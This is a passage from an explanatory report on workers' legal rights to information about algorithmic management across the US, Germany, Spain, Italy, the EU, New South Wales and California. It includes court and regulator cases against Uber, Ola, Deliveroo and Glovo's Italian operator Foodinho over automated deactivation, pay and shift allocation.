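Only a union that already represents the employees can use this right. A single picker cannot use it, and neither can a union still trying to win an election at the warehouse. The act also excludes independent contractors, supervisors, farm workers and domestic workers. Government employees come under other laws.

As general counsel of the NLRB, Jennifer Abruzzo decided which cases the agency prosecuted. In an October 2022 memo, she urged the Board to presume that an employer breaks the law if its monitoring and algorithmic management, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. Even employers with a good business reason would normally have had to tell employees which technologies they used, why, and what they did with the data. This would have helped workers without a union. But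 a general counsel's memo does not bind the Board, and her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it in February 2025. The withdrawal did not affect employers' duty to supply information to unions, which rests on the statute and the Supreme Court's rulings.

An American union can delay the introduction of scanners but cannot veto it. An employer normally has to bargain before it makes a substantial change to working conditions. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may introduce the change on the terms of its final offer. A broad management-rights clause in the existing agreement may also have waived the union's right to bargain over the change.

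The Board's remedies are also weak. The act provides for no fines, so an employer that unlawfully withholds information usually faces only an order to hand it over. In February 2026 the Board declined to make employers compensate workers for refusing to bargain while contesting a union's election victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). The Board reasoned that such compensation would in effect impose an agreement, which it has no authority to do, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. A company that contests a union's victory in court can therefore withhold information for a long time at little cost.

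### How a German works council can stop a system

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance, so a council can keep devices such as scanners switched off. The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device counts if it is capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the right extends to ordinary programs. In 2018 the court applied it to a spreadsheet of staff attendance.

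In the warehouse, the process would run as follows.

1. The company tells the works council about the scanners while it is still planning them and supplies the necessary documents. Since 2021, section 90 has expressly included plans to use AI.
2. The council works out what the software records and what supervisors could do with the data. It can call in an expert at the company's expense.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, which binds the company and applies directly to its employees. The company may not use the scanners in the meantime, even for a trial that records real employees.
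4. If the talks fail, either side can go to a conciliation board. The company and the council each appoint half of its members and agree on a neutral chair. If they cannot agree, a labour court appoints one.
5. The members first vote without the chair. If they are tied, they deliberate again and the chair joins the second vote. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement.
6. If the company switches on the scanners before there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to order it to stop. In urgent cases the court can issue a temporary order.

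The council therefore has a veto only until the board decides. The board must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees, and it might well allow the scanners but ban individual rankings or require the company to delete the timing data after a month. Either side has two weeks to ask a labour court to overturn a decision that exceeds the board's discretion.

Section 87 does not list parameters that an employer must disclose, but a council can refuse to sign until it understands how the software sets targets. This gives the council more leverage when the employer is short of time, for example when a company wants its scanners working before Christmas. Employers' associations have long objected to this leverage. They want to limit co-determination to devices whose purpose is monitoring, because even a minor software update can now require negotiations. Their objection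 has some merit for spreadsheets, but much less for software that ranks people.

Section 80(3) allows a council that lacks technical knowledge to consult an expert. Normally, the council must show that it needs one, and the employer can dispute this. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the task and the cost, and if the employer refuses, the council has to go to court. The act does not define AI, so a company could argue that scanners with a fixed formula do not qualify.

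Co-determination under no. 6 also depends on whether the employer can monitor employees. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The company could not see what they typed, so it could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. A system that schedules shifts without recording how individuals behave might fall outside no. 6 for the same reason, although other parts of section 87 cover working hours and the principles of pay.

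### What employers must disclose in Spain and Italy

Article 64.4(d) of Spain's Workers' Statute explicitly covers algorithms. It requires a company to inform its works council of the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms and AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on who gets or keeps a job, including profiling. Spain introduced the rule in 2021 together with a presumption that delivery couriers are employees, but the rule applies in every sector.

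The statute does not define parameters, rules or instructions. On an ordinary reading, the parameters of the scanner software would include an item's weight, the walking distance and a picker's past speed. The rules would determine how the software uses these to set a target, and the instructions would include any order to favour speed over rest. The company might not have to supply the source code. But it could not avoid disclosure by having a supervisor sign each warning, because the article also covers systems that affect a decision without making it.

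The Spanish right is weaker once the council has the information. Article 64 also gives the council 15 days to offer an opinion before the company introduces or revises a system for organising and monitoring work, but the company may ignore it. The statute does not provide for a paid expert, and the maximum fine for withholding the information is €7,500, which would hardly deter a large warehouse operator.

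Italy's 2022 transparency decree originally required more detail. Employers had to disclose the logic of their systems, the main parameters used to program or train them, how accurate they were, and whether they might discriminate. On the last two points, the decree required more of ordinary employers, such as warehouses, than the Platform Work Directive later required of platforms. Employers had to give the information to each worker and to the company's union bodies. Workers could request more, directly or through a union, and the employer had 30 days to reply in writing.

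The 2023 amendment narrowed these duties to fully automated systems and exempted systems protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. The scanner company could now argue that its warnings fall outside the decree because a supervisor makes the final decision. The pickers' union could reply that the software sets the target times with no human involvement. This argument would hardly have mattered under the original text, which also covered systems that only supplied information for a manager's decision.

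Italian unions can also use an older rule to delay some systems. Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 requires an employer to reach an agreement with union bodies before it installs equipment that could monitor workers remotely. If they cannot agree, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for permission. The rule exempts tools that employees use to do their work. A company would probably claim this exemption for a handheld scanner, but the ranking software behind it is harder to describe as a tool that the pickers use.

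### The European minimum

Directive 2002/14, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees, sets minimum requirements in every member state. Governments choose whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to individual workplaces with at least 20. Under Article 4(2)(c), employers must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions "likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or in contractual relations". They must do so with the aim of reaching an agreement, and early enough for the representatives to study the plan.

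The directive dates from 2002 and does not mention algorithms, so a union first has to show that new software will bring a substantial change. A system that sets every picker's pace probably qualifies, but an update that gives past speed more weight in the targets might not, although it could affect the pickers just as much. The directive gives representatives no right to block a decision or to have an expert at the employer's expense. Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive does give workers' representatives on larger platforms a right to such an expert.

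The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds a duty to notify. It treats most AI for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or evaluating workers as high-risk, along with AI that monitors workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it (Article 26(7)). Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the act puts fewer obligations on organisations that use such systems than on those that supply them. Article 26(7) does not require the employer to explain how the system sets a target or to consult anyone about it. Other laws may still require consultation, and the act leaves duties under Directive 2002/14 intact, according to *Recital 92*,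 an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the European Commission.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to notify workers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, a page on a website that tracks the EU AI Act, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for workplace systems.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision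 to be solely automated, so it would help a picker whose supervisor dismissed her based on the software's output. But it gives her union no right to an explanation, so the union could not use it to examine the system as a whole.

Companies and workers could disagree about whether Article 86 already applies. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A worker could therefore argue that her right began in August 2026. Her employer could reply that the postponed sections include the rules defining a high-risk system, so no workplace system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The employer's argument seems stronger, because Article 86 has nothing to apply to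 without that definition.

### Plans for a general EU law

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that existing EU law leaves workers in conventional employment underprotected. The AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI, which could include scanners that apply a fixed formula. A system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. They want a common set of rights for all sectors, and they say notice shortly before installation is no substitute for bargaining over a system's design.

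The European Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 asked the Commission to propose a law covering every worker and employer in the EU. One recommendation would settle the uncertainty over Directive 2002/14. New systems or updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time would automatically count as substantial changes, so employers would have to consult on them. Representatives could also demand a review of a system if they had good reason to suspect bias, faults or a danger to health.

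The resolution is more cautious on disclosure, calling for a general description of how a system works, "limited to what is necessary" for workers to do their jobs, understand the system's influence and exercise their rights. It does not mention the main parameters, which platforms must disclose under the Platform Work Directive. But another recommendation calls for protection at least equivalent to the directive's, so a union could argue that the parameters should be included.

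The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose what Parliament wants. The Commission answered it on 10 March, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), and now plans to cover algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act. It consulted European unions and employers on the plan from 20 July to 28 September. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the consultation's aims. The unions and employers could also negotiate their own agreement.

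The content of the act is still in dispute. The ETUC complained in July that the Commission's options included non-legislative measures, which it said would not bring the change workers need. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, has warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. As of the summer, the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

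At the end of November the Commission had not yet adopted the proposal. Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Commission vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would be adopted in early December, which would only begin the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and its transposition deadline came five years later. On the same timetable, pickers would gain enforceable rights around the end of 2031.

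### Inspection under safety law in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has instead used health and safety law. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 lets certain union officials demand help to inspect the software. But that power was not yet in force in June 2026, according to *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, a page from the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW. SafeWork must first draft guidelines, consult the public on them for four to six weeks, and publish the final version at least a month before the power takes effect.

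Union officials already have a narrower right. Those with a safety entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission may enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach of safety law and inspect any relevant work system, which SafeWork says includes digital systems. But they can learn very little if they can't log in. The new power would let them require the company to give "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect the system, which might mean that an employee logs in, opens the settings and shows how the software calculates targets.

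The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", so a company could not object that its scanners are too simple to be AI. Under the act, the company also has to consider whether its software creates unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or leads to unlawful discrimination. These duties give officials something specific to investigate. For example, an official who suspected that target times were causing back injuries could ask to see whether the software allowed extra time for heavy items.

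The bill changed before it became law. OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, an article on a union-run safety website, reports that officials must give 48 hours' notice before they inspect a digital system. A company could use those two days to find the right technician or to loosen the targets, so an official would do well to ask for past settings and logs as well as the current screen. As first introduced, the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) made refusal an offence, with a fine about five times as high for companies as for individuals.

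The power covers only suspected breaches of safety law, so a union could not use it merely to check whether bonuses were fair. The union also could not switch off a system it considered dangerous, although a SafeWork inspector can prohibit an activity that poses a serious risk. The state's safety law protects contractors as well as employees, so a self-employed courier like Marta could benefit if the union were entitled to represent her.

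### How the rights compare

The table shows what each law gives unions or other workers' representatives. The Italian entry describes the transparency decree as it has stood since 2023, and the New South Wales entry describes a power that had not yet taken effect in June 2026.

| Law | Trigger | What representatives can see | Paid expert | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: National Labor Relations Act | A union's request | Information relevant to bargaining or a grievance | No | No, but the employer must usually bargain first |
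| Germany: Works Constitution Act | A plan for a system that can monitor employees | Documents on the plan, and whatever else the council negotiates | Yes, if it must assess AI | Yes, until agreement or a conciliation decision |
| Spain: Workers' Statute | Use of an algorithm that affects working conditions or jobs | Parameters, rules and instructions | No | No |
| Italy: transparency decree | Use of a fully automated system | Logic, main parameters, accuracy and possible discrimination | No | No, but the 1970 law can hold up monitoring equipment |
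| EU: Directive 2002/14 | A decision likely to change work substantially | Enough information to study the plan and respond | No | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 26(7), from December 2027 | Planned use of high-risk AI | Notice that workers will be subject to it | No | No |
| New South Wales: Digital Work Systems Act | A suspected breach of safety law | The system itself, with the company's help | No | No |

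Spanish and Italian rules specify what an employer must disclose about algorithms far more precisely than German law does, but a German works council is better placed to act on what it learns. American unions can ask very specific questions if they know enough about a system to formulate them. In Spain, the company must supply the information without being asked.

### Workers with no representative

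Most of these rights do not help workers who have no union or works council to exercise them. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but they have to organise an election to get one. Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have a council, though these workplaces tend to be large and employ roughly two-fifths of the private-sector workforce.

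In Spain, the right to information about algorithms also depends on the size of the workplace. Works councils exist only in workplaces with at least 50 employees. Workplaces with six to 49 employees can elect staff delegates, who have the same right. Smaller workplaces cannot elect delegates, so a shop with four staff and an automated scheduling app has no representative to receive the app's parameters.

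Some people lack these rights because of their job or status. Senior executives in Germany cannot vote for a works council, and American supervisors have no protected right to bargain through a union. Self-employed workers generally cannot use works councils or protected union bargaining, even if software controls their work as closely as an employee's. Job applicants have no representative, although Spanish works councils can learn about the algorithms that screen them.

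A few rules do cover workers who have no representative. In Italy, the employer must give the required information directly to each worker, and must also send it to local branches of the main unions if the company has no union body. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to notify affected workers themselves, so a picker in a warehouse with no union should at least learn that a high-risk system is evaluating her. To find out how it scored her, she would still have to request this herself under the GDPR.

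## What courts and regulators have made companies reveal

If a company refuses a worker's request under the GDPR, a court or regulator can order it to answer. The fullest test of such requests came when no more than 13 drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. Nearly all the drivers worked in Britain, but Dutch judges decided the cases because both companies handled drivers' data through Dutch subsidiaries.

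### What the drivers asked for

The drivers belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) or had the support of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's closure of their accounts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Six drivers asked Uber for data and three asked Ola. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021). They had just won the UK Supreme Court case that gave Uber drivers worker status.

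The drivers asked for much more than trip records. They wanted to know how Uber's "batched matching" allocated rides. Such a system collects requests for a few seconds and then pairs a group of passengers and drivers at once, so the nearest driver does not always get the job. The drivers also asked how Uber set the fare it quotes before a ride and how it averaged their ratings. From Ola, they wanted the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on each of them.

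The companies argued that their software had not made the decisions alone, and that the decisions had not affected the drivers seriously enough for the GDPR to require an explanation.

### A weak start in 2021

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court mostly sided with the companies. It did not think that allocating or pricing rides affected drivers seriously enough. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team investigated every fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account. The court accepted this description and regarded the procedure as meaningful human intervention.

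Ola lost on one point, its automated deductions from drivers' earnings. Its software made these deductions for rides it classified as invalid, and no employee took part. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the role they played in the deductions. According to the legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision.

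A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of dismissed drivers, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. Uber had not defended the claim, so the judges gave a default judgment without testing whether Uber employees had reviewed the dismissals.

### The appeal of April 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this on 4 April 2023. It found that the companies made automated decisions with significant effects when they assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers, scored them for fraud and deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud.

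The finding on prices matters most for other platforms. Uber's system prices every ride a driver does. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) quotes the judges' description of these prices as "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determine his income. Although a company can plausibly say that a single fare has little effect on a driver, Marta's €4.60 offer would meet the test on the judges' reasoning.

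Uber defended the account closures with the same argument that had worked in 2021. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

This time the judges wanted proof that the employees had influenced the result. Uber did not explain how they had done so, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The team worked in Kraków, and nobody there had contacted three of the four drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. The judges concluded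 that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, which the court thought made human involvement plausible enough. Worker Info Exchange's announcement gives the impression that all four drivers won, but the law firm goes through the judgment driver by driver and reports that three won.

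Once the court accepted that a person had taken part in the decision, the driver also lost his claim to an explanation of the software's logic, although the same kind of fraud signal had set off his case. A company could therefore respond to the ruling by adding a short interview. The interview would help a driver who can clear up a misunderstanding, but he might learn less about the software than he would have without it. An interview also does not prove that the interviewer had the authority to disagree with the software.

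### What an explanation has to contain

The appeal court read the ambiguous "at least" in Article 15 narrowly and limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) finds the court's linguistic argument unconvincing because the English and French texts also allow a broader reading. He notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. He prefers the Austrian view because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes.

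The court was more generous to drivers about what the companies had to disclose. It required Uber and Ola to give the factors they had taken into account and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. For a fare, a company might say that distance counts most, followed by demand in the area, and whether the driver's own history plays any part. The companies did not have to publish a formula. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

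The court also ordered the companies to give drivers their internal profiles and performance tags. Such tags can be more useful than a list of factors because they give a driver something specific to contest, such as an employee labelling him "aggressive" after one complaint.

Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, help fraudsters evade its checks and benefit competitors. The court accepted that a company may protect secrets but found that refusing all information was neither necessary nor proportionate. Uber could have given a partial explanation and withheld the sensitive details.

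Ola also argued that the drivers were abusing their data rights because a union and a campaign group supported them. The court rejected this argument too, but the proposed Digital Omnibus could revive it.

### Winning an order and getting an answer

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers, one in Britain and one in Portugal, meaningful information about their dismissals. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). ADCU, which was on the winning side, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was withholding information deliberately because doing so served its business. Uber maintained throughout that trained staff had reviewed the accounts.

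The penalty gave the order some force, which the Austrian credit customer's first court victory had lacked. But €584,000 is a small sum for Uber, and by then the drivers had been in litigation for about three years to find out why they had lost their accounts. Few drivers could do that without an organisation's support.

### The €825 million fine

A group of French drivers complained to a regulator instead of going to court, which cost less but took even longer. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed the complaint on behalf of 171 drivers with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The GDPR assigns a cross-border case to the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took over the investigation.

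The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The authority's summary, which the European Data Protection Board published as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and makes two findings.

- **Automated deactivation.** Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed their accounts permanently. The drivers could earn nothing through Uber while they were blocked. This broke the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22.
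- **Poor information.** Uber did not tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. This broke Article 13, which requires a company to supply such information when it collects a person's data, without waiting for a request.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the fault in the deactivations as a "complete absence of human intervention". The Amsterdam judges had faced a harder question, because Uber could name a team in Kraków that looked at the cases. The court dealt with the permanent closure of accounts for fraud, while in fraud cases CNIL objected to the temporary block that comes first.

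That block may last only hours, and Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that drivers could trigger one by taking a detour that the software classed as unnecessary, or by accepting trips they apparently did not mean to complete. A closed road could cause such a detour. Even a short block on a busy evening is expensive for a driver who rents his car by the week.

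Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

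Uber had about 120,000 drivers in Europe at the time of an earlier set of violations, according to the Dutch authority's announcement *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. On that basis, the 126 drivers whose accounts it closed for this reason were roughly one in a thousand. But that number covers only one year out of five and excludes everyone whom the software blocked on suspicion of fraud, who may have been far more numerous. The authority has not published a total.

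The fine reflects the size of the company more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover in the year before the decision, so Uber's growth since 2022 raised the possible penalty for conduct that had already ended. PPC Land, a trade publication, puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which would allow a maximum fine of about €1.78 billion. The actual fine was about 1.85% of turnover.

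On that last point, the authority says only that Uber "has now stopped the violations". This is better evidence of change than a company's press release because it comes from the body that investigated. But it does not show what replaced the old procedure, or whether any new reviewers do more than confirm the software's recommendations.

The same French complaint had already produced two fines. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for giving drivers poor information and obstructing those who tried to use their rights. Its chair at the time, Aleid Wolfsen, said Uber had put "all sorts of obstacles" in their way. In July 2024 the authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. Uber is contesting both fines.

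None of this money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

On 31 December 2020, the labour court in Bologna, Italy, reached a finding about an algorithm's effects without learning how the algorithm worked. Three local unions of the CGIL confederation had brought the case against Deliveroo.

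Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts for the following week through the app. Every Monday the app opened the calendar at 11 a.m. to the riders with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. to a second group and at 5 p.m. to everyone else. By then the good shifts had often gone. A rider's group depended on his reliability and his participation in the busiest periods, the evenings from Friday to Sunday. His reliability fell if he missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead.

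The unions objected that the reliability score took no account of the reason for an absence. A rider who joined a strike lost points just like one who had overslept, and then had to choose from worse shifts. Legally, this is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The protected characteristic here was personal belief, which the court took to include support for a union.

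The judge did not need the code for this. Deliveroo's contract and its instructions to riders described the 24-hour rule and the three booking times, and riders could testify to how the system treated them. Under Italian law, once claimants in a discrimination case establish facts that make discrimination likely, the company has to prove that there was none. Deliveroo could have done so by explaining exactly how it calculated the statistics, but it did not, and the judge held this against it.

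Deliveroo also weakened its case by correcting riders' statistics after some accidents and when the app had broken down. This showed that it could account for the reason for an absence, and the judge concluded that it had chosen to ignore strikes and illness.

The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publicise the ruling. Deliveroo complained that the case had produced no actual instance of discrimination and that the judge had relied on a hypothetical one. This is a largely fair description of the evidence. The ruling establishes how the rule would affect a striker, but not how many riders lost shifts or how much income they lost. Establishing those figures would have required the booking records.

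Deliveroo had already withdrawn the booking system in early November 2020, about two months before the decision. The judge ruled anyway because changing the software did not undo past discrimination.

The same legal method could work in other cases. A union that suspects a scoring rule of penalising illness may do better to collect the company's published instructions and a few clear examples than to spend years demanding the formula. But the method depends on knowing the rule, so it would not have worked if Deliveroo had fed absences into a machine-learning model and told riders nothing.

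### What inspectors found at Foodinho

Unlike an individual claimant, a data protection authority can send inspectors to visit a company, question staff and examine the system while it is running. The Italian authority, the Garante, has used these powers twice against Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy.

The authority's first decision on Foodinho, in June 2021, followed inspections in 2019. Foodinho used an "excellence score" to decide which riders could book shifts first. The score was based on customer and restaurant ratings and on the riders' work. It favoured riders who accepted orders quickly and delivered many, and penalised those who refused orders. The authority found that the company had not properly explained the system to riders and had no adequate way to check that its results were accurate and fair. Riders also had no procedure for reaching a human and contesting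 a decision, although a low score could shut them out of work.

The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It gave the company 60 days to start correcting the violations and another 90 to finish the changes to its algorithms. It also told Foodinho to prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback, since a customer can give a rider a low rating because of his accent rather than his service. A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in 2023.

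The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. After his death, the company sent him a standard message saying that it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that Foodinho had used facial recognition to verify riders' identities without a valid legal basis. It also found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, including when they were not working. The app did this while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when a rider had closed it. A rider could hardly have discovered this by requesting a copy of her data, because she might never have received the location records held by other companies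 and would not have known to ask for them.

The authority banned the facial recognition and ordered the company to switch off location tracking when the app was in the background, rewrite its deactivation messages, and put trained staff in charge of deactivation decisions. It also found, for the second time in three years, that riders had no proper way to challenge the automated score and the allocation of orders, so an order to change a system does not prove that the company changed it. Italian unions meanwhile brought their own cases against Foodinho under labour law.

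### Few claimants and old systems

Individual cases produce detailed findings about very few people. The Amsterdam appeal court examined four dismissals closely enough to distinguish one from the other three, but it could not determine how many of Uber's other dismissals lacked a real review. Court records don't show that number either, because drivers sue when they have a serious grievance and someone to pay a lawyer, and companies that answer requests properly don't appear in judgments. Inspections cover more people. The finding about Foodinho's location tracking, for example, applied to everyone who used the app.

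Both routes are slow. The French drivers complained in 2020 about conduct that had begun in 2018, and the authority decided in 2026, after the violations had ended. Part of the delay comes from procedures that protect the company, such as its right to respond to the evidence, and part from passing a case between two countries' regulators. A late ruling can still help drivers claim compensation, and other companies can learn from it what a court will accept as human review. But a driver who wants to know how Uber prices rides now needs to ask about the current system.

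The public also learns less than the claimants do, because when a court orders a company to explain a fare or a fraud score, the explanation goes to the drivers who sued. The judgment usually records what the company had to disclose but not the explanation itself. The Dutch authority's summary lists the triggers for deactivation but not the rating at which Uber's software closed an account.

### A claim for all the drivers at once

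Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of a whole group, which could address the small number of claimants. On 2 September 2026, the foundation WIE International filed a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam over algorithmic pay. It seeks to represent everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. Uber denies the allegations.

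WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, the official extract of the writ, lists three complaints against Uber. The foundation says Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software alone decide which driver gets a ride and what the driver earns from it. It also says Uber had no lawful basis for training its models on drivers' data and did not inform them properly, and that it sent their data to the United States without adequate safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023.

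The 2023 appeal ruling gives the first complaint a good legal basis, because the court has already treated pricing and allocation as automated decisions with significant effects. But the earlier drivers wanted an explanation, whereas the foundation wants Uber to stop the practice and destroy the personal data it has used for the pricing models. If the foundation won, Uber would have to change how it sets pay.

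Article 22 makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, so much may depend on whether automated pricing is necessary for Uber's contract with its drivers. Uber could argue that staff could not price millions of rides by hand. The foundation says no exception applies. It could point out that Uber used to calculate pay from time and distance at published rates, which required a computer but not a model trained on the drivers' behaviour.

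The claim for compensation is based on data that drivers obtained through access requests. Oxera, an economics consultancy hired by the foundation, used the data to make a preliminary estimate of losses.

| Drivers in the data | Share whose hourly earnings fell | Average loss given by the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 a year |
| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 a year |

These are large losses, but the Dutch figure means that slightly more than half of the drivers lost nothing. The averages appear to cover only drivers whose earnings fell, so multiplying them by the number of Uber drivers would greatly exaggerate the damage. Drivers who already suspected that their pay was falling may also have been more likely to ask for their data. Hourly pay can also drop because more drivers join or demand weakens, and Oxera will have to separate these causes from the effect of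 the algorithm. The Oxford study of Uber pay, which used drivers' own records, has the same problem.

Even so, the estimate is an advance on the 2021 cases, because a single driver's file could not have supported it. The writ uses access rights to gather evidence for a larger case. Uber will presumably have to answer with its own figures, and in defending itself it might disclose more about pay than any individual request has yet obtained.

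### California's access right from 2027

California will soon give employees a comparable right under its consumer privacy law, which also covers job applicants and independent contractors who live in the state. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions apply to employers from 1 January 2027. They cover hiring, pay, work allocation, promotion, suspension and dismissal. The law applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $27 million and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data.

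An employee will be able to ask why the company used the system on her, how the system's logic produced a result from her data, and what part the result played in the decision. The employer must also notify people before it uses such a system on them. In some cases they can opt out, unless the employer offers a proper appeal to a human.

Like the Amsterdam court, California limits the right to decisions that software makes without real human involvement, but its rules define that involvement more explicitly. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Uber's defence failed in 2023 largely because it lacked evidence on such points. A Californian employer can arrange its procedures in advance to meet these conditions, in which case the employee loses this right to an explanation.

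The rules let a business leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud. Employees cannot sue over a refused request because only the agency and the state's attorney general can enforce this part of the law. A driver in Los Angeles whose employer sends her a vague answer must therefore complain to them and hope one takes up her case.

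## Trade secrets as a ground for refusal

Uber told the Amsterdam judges that explaining its software would expose trade secrets, and Wolt wanted a trade-secret exemption in Estonia's law. This objection is hard for a worker to answer because she cannot see the information the company wants to keep secret.

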